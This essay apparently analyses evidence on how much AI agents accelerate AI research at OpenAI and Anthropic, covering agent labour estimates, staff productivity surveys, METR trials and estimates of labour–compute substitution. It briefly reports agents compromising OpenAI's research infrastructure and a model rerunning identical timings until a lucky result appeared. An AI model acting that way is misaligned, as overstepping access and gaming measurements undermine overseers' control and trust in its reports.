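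This evidence suggests that OpenAI's research labour in mid-August was between 1.4 and 3 times what its people could have supplied alone. By October, a q of 0.35 would have been enough to reach the threefold figure.

A single total also doesn't show which work the agents add to. Amdahl's law applies here too. If coding, debugging and monitoring take up 70% of researchers' time and agents make all of it instantaneous, each researcher can still finish at most 3.3 times as much, because the other 30% takes as long as before. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

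### A hundredfold rise from almost nothing

When OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the share of its compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. The Decoder reports that the agents' token use grew about 22-fold in the same period, and that OpenAI acknowledged that neither number directly measures research progress.

A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew a hundredfold must have started below 1%. Growth from so low a base is a poor guide to growth in total labour. If agent-workdays per human workday had risen from 0.03 to 3, with q equal to 1, the agents' contribution would have grown a hundredfold, but total labour would have grown only about fourfold, from 1.03 to 4.

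Compute for coding agents grew at least a hundredfold while tokens grew 22-fold. If both figures cover the same activity, each token took at least 4.5 times as much compute as before. Larger models and longer inputs could both have that effect.

The formulas for extra labour hold experimental compute fixed, but agents run on chips that could have run experiments. Suppose coding agents' share of compute rose from 0.2% to 20%, cutting the compute left for experiments by a fifth. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.45 for compute, that loss alone would slow software progress by about a tenth. The agents would have to make up for this slowdown before they produced any net speed-up. In practice OpenAI's total compute was growing, so its researchers may never have noticed a shortage.

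### The effect on progress

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose as Codex use grew. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, and researchers with more chips run more experiments even without agents. More experiments also don't necessarily mean more progress, since agents make it easy to run ones that a busy person would have skipped.

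Specific results are more persuasive. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits Sol with rewriting kernels, the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%, so the same hardware can serve 25% more. Sol also improved a small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead so the main model can check them all at once. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, oversaw its training, and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

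If better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year, a 25% gain amounts to about ten weeks of progress. That is the size of the gain, but the speed-up depends on how much sooner the gain arrived because of the agents. If OpenAI's engineers would have found the same savings a month later on their own, the agents saved a month on this one project.

Kernels are unusually easy to check, which helps explain how Sol could rewrite them in July when agents were failing at three quarters of complex inference tasks in October. Most research has nothing like the kernel test, which can quickly show whether a new version is faster and still gives the right answers. OpenAI also built special tools for these tests, so an agent can fail many times with little harm.

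Agents contribute less to choosing ideas, though this may be changing. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas that the report sampled for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

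None of this is a measured speed-up, and OpenAI's September report gives no figure for one. OpenAI says there that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expects the overall pace to lag behind its measures of agent use and research activity. The Rundown AI's account of the November report gives no speed-up for OpenAI either, though the report itself has a section on "OpenAI ECI". The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so its trend could show whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before.

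Even a clear acceleration in that score would not show what caused it. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's trend on the index became about twice as steep in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. The change came with reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this may have been the same change arriving later.

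On this reading, OpenAI's trend has broken once, with roughly steady progress before and after. It is too early to tell whether this means its agents have had little effect, because agent runtime overtook human labour only in June 2026, and a model released that autumn also draws on research from well before then.

Anthropic has at least let outsiders look for a speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and the two periods METR compared differed in more than their use of agents.

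### What would isolate a speed-up

The ideal way to measure the speed-up would be to compare two copies of OpenAI that started with the same staff, software and chips, only one of which had agents. After six months, each would measure how much less compute it needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The speed-up would be the ratio between the two rates of improvement. If labour was between 1.8 and 4.1 times its level without agents, the power law with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 predicts a speed-up between 1.4 and 2.2. The actual speed-up would probably be lower, because agents mostly add parallel labour.

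Comparing OpenAI before and after June 2026 would not isolate the benefit of the agents, because its compute was growing and its models were changing. It also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then tightened its security rules. The comparison would include the slowdown from these interruptions.

Random assignment deals with such problems, but so far researchers have mostly used it to measure uplift. METR (2026) had 57 software developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This design stopped working well as AI became more widely used. If developers leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, the study misses the work on which AI helps most. METR found these selection effects severe enough to change the design.

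A later pilot avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a clean comparison of two models on one task, but it doesn't show how much faster people were than they would have been without AI. Someone who finishes one script sooner may also wait just as long for the next large experiment.

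To measure a speed-up, a company would have to randomly assign agents to whole research teams and follow the teams for months. It would also have to fix each team's compute, because teams with agents might otherwise attract more chips. Researchers quickly move chips to whatever work is open to them. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the compute used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

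Teams also share code, so a team without agents would benefit from tools that other teams' agents had repaired, and the measured effect would be too small. Taking agents away from researchers who now depend on them would also be unpopular. A more practical trial would use the launch of a new model. OpenAI's staff already work with new models before the public does, so the company could give each one to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, then compare how much each group's work reduced the compute needed for a given score. This would measure research progress rather than activity, though it would capture only the speed-up from newer agents over older ones, which is part of the total.

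## Anthropic staff who report a fourfold productivity gain

Anthropic's figure comes from a staff survey, whereas OpenAI's figures start from how long its agents run. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. The model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks published in April, describes the answers as widely spread and puts their geometric mean, a kind of average suited to multiples, at about four.

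Respondents to the poll were asked to compare against having no AI models at all, so their answers include whatever they had already gained from older ones. They were also asked to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra jobs that people do only because AI makes them easy. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think such details through, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

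Staff were more cautious about what the model could do alone. Of 18 people in a separate survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The weaknesses they reported included managing a vague, week-long task and checking its own work. The system card describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. The model did so, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which just timed identical code again until a lucky measurement turned up. A measure of output based on the number of experiments would include these.

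### Eight times as much code

Counting merged code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025.

If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged then. People who hand most of their coding to an agent are surely not typing more code than before, so Claude's real share is probably higher. Anthropic says its method of attributing lines has gaps, and that the remaining 20% includes code that other programs generate automatically. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

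Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa used 2.83 instead of eight when estimating uplift from it. The amount of code can grow faster than its value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on the fixes, so, though useful, they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

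Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck, even though an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them.

### Research work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI leads a task, which means it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

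To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Claude was therefore assessing its own contribution, and the two models could make the same mistakes, such as missing the hours a person spent thinking before writing the instruction.

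Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not convert directly into uplift. If Claude completely took over 26% of the hours that staff used to spend on research, they would get 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). To reach four times, they would also have to do the other 74% of their work about three times as fast.

In February, a month before staff reported their fourfold gain, Claude led almost none of the work. If the gain was real, nearly all of it must have come from Claude helping with work that people still led. Most of the delegation came after the poll, so the gain could well have reached fourfold by August even if the March figure was too high.

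Anthropic's later system cards focus on whether AI can replace its researchers. The Claude Mythos 5 card rates the model's AI research ability "well below" that of Anthropic's engineers and in line with the expected trend. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to substituting for research staff. These judgements are compatible with a large productivity gain, since a tool can make people much faster without being close to replacing them.

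### Speed and value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the answers depended heavily on the question. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI.

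METR gives an example of how speed and value come apart. A researcher spends 10% of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand, and does everything else at the usual speed. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken

0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report a nearly fourfold speed gain. If the project didn't need the website, the gain in value is close to zero.

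METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys may be thinking about speed in this way. In a survey of 132 staff in August 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. If that share of someone's fourfold output was worth nothing, the rest would still be 2.9 times what they produced before. Some of the extra work is valuable, so this correction is too large.

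The two surveys are only loosely comparable. Only 71 of METR's respondents were researchers, and about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and probably more practice with it, so some of the difference between a twofold and a fourfold gain may be real. But METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the finished work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before.

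They knew about METR's randomised trial from early 2025. It had the same design as the later trial with 57 developers, but with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. METR puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

The slowdown is out of date because coding agents have improved enormously, but the misjudgement is still relevant. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were really working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold gain by the same factor would give 2.7. There is no good reason to expect the factor to stay the same with different people and far better tools, but it shows how far people can honestly misjudge their own speed.

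METR's later work points to real and growing gains. In its pilot on a fixed research task, a newer model gave a 1.8-fold gain. METR has also compared how long tasks took with various Claude models with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic reports that the preliminary result is a significant speed gain from newer models. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they could still be consistently too high.

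METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticised the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report about models up to Opus 4.6. It found that the survey was little evidence about risk, and its complaints included the small sample and the framing of the questions. The Mythos Preview poll fixed the sample size, with 130 respondents, but a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share.

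Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's uplift was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It uses its preferred strict definition, which counts everything employees do. It also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about this in detail give estimates closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is a low-confidence estimate from one outside group, but the answers to METR's questions about value are similar. An uplift between 1.5x and 3x in March 2026 seems more likely than 4x.

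### Why fourfold uplift would not quadruple progress

Even if the staff were right that AI made them four times as productive on their tasks, software progress would speed up by much less than fourfold.

AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, and the tasks it speeds up least limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If a researcher spends 30 hours a week on coding and analysis and 10 on meetings and decisions, making the coding and analysis four times as fast cuts the same work to 17.5 hours, a 2.3-fold productivity gain.

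Decisions are the harder part to speed up. Anthropic tested Claude models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour during a real session. The models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it chose the models' steps only about 20% of the time. Claude can evidently improve on some of researchers' bad choices, but not yet on most of their good ones.

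Researchers also have to wait for experiments. If an idea takes three days to code and five days to test, making the coding four times as fast cuts the total from 8 days to 5.75, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. A researcher can work on other ideas during the wait, but testing those ideas needs chips too, and the supply of chips hasn't quadrupled. Anthropic also points out in the system card that researchers must test promising ideas at scale.

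Extra easy work adds little as well, since progress may depend more on a few hard problems that take as long as ever.

Anthropic estimates that the fourfold uplift sped up overall AI progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching a factor of two would take an uplift about ten times as large. Redwood Research considers this far too pessimistic. It assumes an exponent of 0.55 for labour and that two thirds of AI progress comes from software, in which case an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough to double the pace. The table applies these assumptions to the estimates of uplift.

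| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Anthropic estimates that doubling the speed of overall progress would take a fortyfold uplift. If progress follows a power law in uplift, the exponent is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress only 1.3 times. A formula with a ceiling could also produce Anthropic's numbers. Redwood Research wants the company to publish its model, since the two views differ on how much warning a fourfold uplift should give.

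Anthropic's benchmark results can't settle this disagreement. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores were rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast by the time of Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. But Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that those gains came from human research with little help from AI. It acknowledges that it can't publish the details that would support this conclusion.

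Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution alone. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Such help could easily make someone feel four times as productive, even though the model didn't come up with the idea.

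### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

A modest speed-up could still matter a great deal if it led to further ones. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check whether this is already happening. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. They call the resulting acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or chips. That requires

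(capability from algorithms) × (effort from capability) × (algorithms from effort) > 1

where each factor measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. The product works like the returns to research effort, r, in that progress accelerates if it is above 1.

On the ECI, a model gains roughly 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 7 points for each tripling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute, so the factor for capability from algorithms is also about 6.5.

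To estimate how much algorithms improve with research effort, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research effort combines people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by spending. It has also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

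They have almost no evidence on how much capability raises research effort, so they work out how large the effect would need to be to reach the threshold. Since 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

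Over a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient, models gain about 7 points. At 15% a point, those gains compound to nearly triple research effort. In the past, companies had to triple their effort each year by adding people and chips just to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. At the 15% threshold, better AI would supply that increase instead, and above it, progress would accelerate.

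To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They take the uplift from AI at the start as roughly zero, because the studies of the time had not clearly shown any, and use Anthropic's fourfold gain for the end. The gain per point is then

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

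or about 9%, which is well below the threshold. At that rate, a year's improvement in algorithms would raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold. To reach 15% a point, the uplift over the same 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold.

The true return was probably even lower. A twofold uplift, the highest median for value in METR's survey, gives only 4% a point. The 9% estimate is also based on treating uplift as research effort, which depends on experiments as well as people. With Redwood Research's exponent, even an accurate fourfold uplift would raise effort by about 5% a point. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the same gain is spread over more points.

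The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of building a model. That would double the factor by which research effort improves algorithms and lower the threshold to about 7%. A 9% return would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But companies have recently put far more compute into running coding agents, as OpenAI's rising agent-workdays illustrate. If total research effort has grown faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in algorithmic progress, the threshold is above 15%.

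Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so the factor of 6.5 may be too high for a company that stops adding chips.

The weakest part of the calculation is still how research effort responds to capability, because that estimate rests on a staff poll. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

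The 9% is also an average over more than a year of improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely help a researcher. The recent return could therefore be well above 9%. If the first 12 of the 16 points made staff 1.5 times as productive, and the last four took them from there to fourfold, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would have brought about 25% each.

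That split is invented, but Anthropic's figures for work that Claude leads do suggest a late rise. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which looks more like a model becoming good enough to delegate to than like steady improvement. Respondents to METR's survey expected slower growth. They put the value gained from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which is growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. If models keep gaining points at the same rate, each point would add less value. But few of these respondents could see what the leading companies were about to release.

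Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. METR's fixed-task pilot, which compared two models, came close. It found a 1.8-fold gain, which would equal 15% per ECI point if the models were about four points apart. If labour's share of research is 0.55, research effort would rise by 15% per point only if the models were about two points apart.

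## Whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, in data from four AI companies

Most of the speed-ups calculated so far depend on a guessed exponent for labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. σ determines whether there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research when compute is fixed. They got one estimate well above 1 and another close to 0.

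### How prices reveal σ

No company has ever multiplied its researchers a thousandfold while keeping the same chips, so the effect has to be inferred from smaller choices. Suppose compute gets cheaper while wages stay the same. If chips can do much of what researchers do, a company will buy many more chips per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it will keep the same mix. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do, which leads to

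ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Each company has its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between them. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee rises sixfold when σ is 2.58, doubles when σ is 1 and doesn't change when σ is 0.

The companies publish little of the data used in this equation. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's accounts, and OpenAI's from its early years as a nonprofit, give total spending on staff. For the other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price per unit of computation for the chips each company was probably using.

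The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that, because a press report gave this ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate cited earlier, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year, implies that research compute was nine times training compute. One critic calculated that their method gives a figure of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute in 2024, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion.

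Whitfill replied that the estimate of σ would still be correct if the error were unrelated to prices. An error that is the same every year, for example, changes only the constant. But Whitfill agreed that a gap this large should make people less confident in the estimates.

### Two estimates

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data. With the larger standard error, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

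The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which sceptics see as the scarce resource. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. σ can't be negative in the model, so the natural reading is zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. However, the range extends up to about 0.7.

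Both results held when Whitfill and Wu excluded 2024, a year in which AI may already have been helping with research, and when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. When they used only data from 2020 onward, the baseline estimate of σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the data from those years alone can't rule out a σ below 1.

In another check, Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, and the baseline estimate of σ fell below 1, from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill has described an adjustment that gives the same number by counting better algorithms as a price cut, since they let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, compute has become cheaper much faster than chips have, and companies have responded less strongly to each price cut. If compute is the right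 input, 0.89 therefore seems a better estimate than 2.58.

The table puts these values into the CES formula with a labour share of 0.5, along with the estimate for American manufacturing.

| Estimate | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 330 | none |
| Baseline, adjusted compute price | 0.89 | 16 | about 300 |
| Manufacturing | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
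| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All these speed-ups are too high if the extra labour comes from many researchers working at once. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a penalty for working in parallel, but they didn't estimate it.

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

The same purchases can support both answers. In an invented example, the price of computation halves relative to wages over a few years. The company's staff grows from 600 to 1,000, while its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow tenfold.

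Research compute per employee has then risen sixfold in response to a halved price, so σ is ln 6 ÷ ln 2, or 2.58. We can also calculate σ by counting near-frontier experiments instead of compute. Each experiment now takes ten times as much compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much as before. The company can still run the same number, but it has more staff, so experiments per employee have fallen by 40%, to 0.6 times the earlier level. This gives a σ of ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ÷ ln 5, or 0.32. If people could substitute for these experiments as well as a σ of 2.58 implies, the company would have cut experiments per employee by 98%.

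For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, which implies that every company in their data can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, whatever the real number was. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because training compute is on both sides of it.

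### Hiring limits and other objections

There are only 27 data points, each for one company in one year, and most come from DeepMind and OpenAI. Four companies are too few for the usual standard errors to be reliable. The model measures labour only by headcount, with no allowance for speed or quality.

A more basic objection is that AI companies may not be choosing the cheapest mix. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. On those numbers, a company minimizing its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic estimated that the actual ratio was 0.28. Whitfill replied with figures reported for OpenAI in 2024: $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7. That is still less than a third of the 2.5 implied by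 the critic's guesses.

Hiring difficulties could explain the gap. A company may want more good researchers but be unable to find, train and manage them quickly enough at any wage it would pay. Staff also receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen sharply in value, and companies get some of their chips through partnerships rather than at market prices. Whitfill accepted that such distortions would bias σ if they changed over time, and suggested that including the previous year's headcount might reduce the bias.

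### Which input is scarce

If they had to choose, Whitfill and Wu would pick the version with near-frontier experiments. They argue that if compute alone were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change σ, but doing so changes σ enormously. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because if both versions are wrong, the addition could make the estimate worse.

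Some history supports their choice. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran small tests of its own. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Both observations would be surprising if small experiments were enough.

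Greenblatt has argued against a low σ for raw compute. Over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by perhaps three or four. If σ were low, people would now be so scarce relative to chips that more chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of compute bottlenecks, found this persuasive for raw compute but less so for near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less.

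Davidson argues that such experiments have become rarer without slowing progress. That may be true of the world's total supply of compute but not of the leading companies. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size.

Even if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, extra labour might be more useful than a σ of zero implies. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same compute is enough for a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat this factor as constant, which is reasonable for data on human researchers. But AI researchers who were twice as good at extrapolating would double the supply of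 useful experiments without more chips.

### A number borrowed from factories

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and gave the example of American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval had estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital. It argued that this was low enough for a software-driven acceleration to fade before algorithms became even ten times as efficient. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on labour markets in developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from a later version of Oberfield and Raval's work, but cautions that the range is for traditional capital, not AI.

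Forethought gives a wider range of economic estimates, with ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. These values imply a maximum speed-up of between about twofold and a hundredfold, so a tenfold speed-up might or might not be possible even if AI research resembled the rest of the economy.

Davidson thinks AI research differs from manufacturing. Someone running a washing machine factory can't test an idea on a tiny version of the factory, as AI researchers can with small models, and has far less to gain from optimising every step. AI companies also have several routes to better software, including more efficient experiments, better data and better tools built around existing models. A company can put its extra labour into whichever route needs the least compute, so a bottleneck would stop progress only if it blocked every route.

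Davidson also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. Their median answer was six times. This is above the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies for unlimited labour, so either the researchers were too optimistic or the ceiling is too low. The first is quite possible, since only eight people answered and none of them has seen such a company.

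Davidson expects that if companies need time to reorganise around abundant labour, fast-thinking AIs would do it in days or weeks instead of years. In the extreme case, an unlimited number of AIs could replace the chips by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. This is completely impractical, but it means that no ceiling can be absolute. The argument about reorganisation is more useful, though it assumes that research can be done with much less compute and that AIs would quickly find out how.

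### Labour's share of progress

The ceiling also depends on labour's share, s, which was assumed to be 0.5 in the table. Greenblatt estimated s from poll questions and guesswork. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, even after adapting. Under the power law, this makes compute's exponent log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4. If doubling both people and chips would double the pace, the two exponents add up to 1, so labour's exponent is 0.6, close to Redwood Research's 0.55.

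This estimate comes from a question about losing compute, and a formula that caps the speed-up from extra labour can fit the same answer. If σ and the labour share are both 0.71, cutting compute to a tenth would also slow research 2.5-fold under that formula. But a thousand times the labour would speed research up only 15-fold, compared with 63-fold under the power law, and no amount of extra labour could speed it up more than 22-fold.

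Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use spending to estimate a much lower labour share. In a competitive market, a company that spends well divides its money between people and compute in proportion to their exponents. They estimate that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, with a central value of about two thirds, which leaves about one third for labour. Under the power law, a thousand times the labour would then give a tenfold speed-up. With the manufacturing σ, no amount of extra labour would give more than a 2.8-fold speed-up.

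If companies want to employ more good researchers but can't get them, they spend less on labour than its value to them would justify, and one third is too low an estimate of labour's share. The true share is probably between one third and 0.6, which is a wide range when labour increases a thousandfold.

### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, propose that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour would cost less than varying the number of people. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. They also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, which would give direct evidence on whether near-frontier experiments are necessary.

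The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would need to be implausibly precise, because with a labour share of 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58 and 1.38-fold if it is 0.71. Asking about a tenfold or hundredfold change would distinguish these two cases better, but managers would have no experience of such a change.

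### Better thinking on the same chip

Another approach is to hold compute fixed and see how much better researchers can do with it. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* does this for experimental taste, their term for skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar one as an example. The goal is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

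The model under test describes an experiment to a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next. This division of work separates good experimental judgement from fast coding. The model under test has 40 hours of computing time on the chip and 120 hours overall, with no other limit on how much it thinks.

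Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks under the same limits, with the same AI coder. They paid the experts to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours first, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

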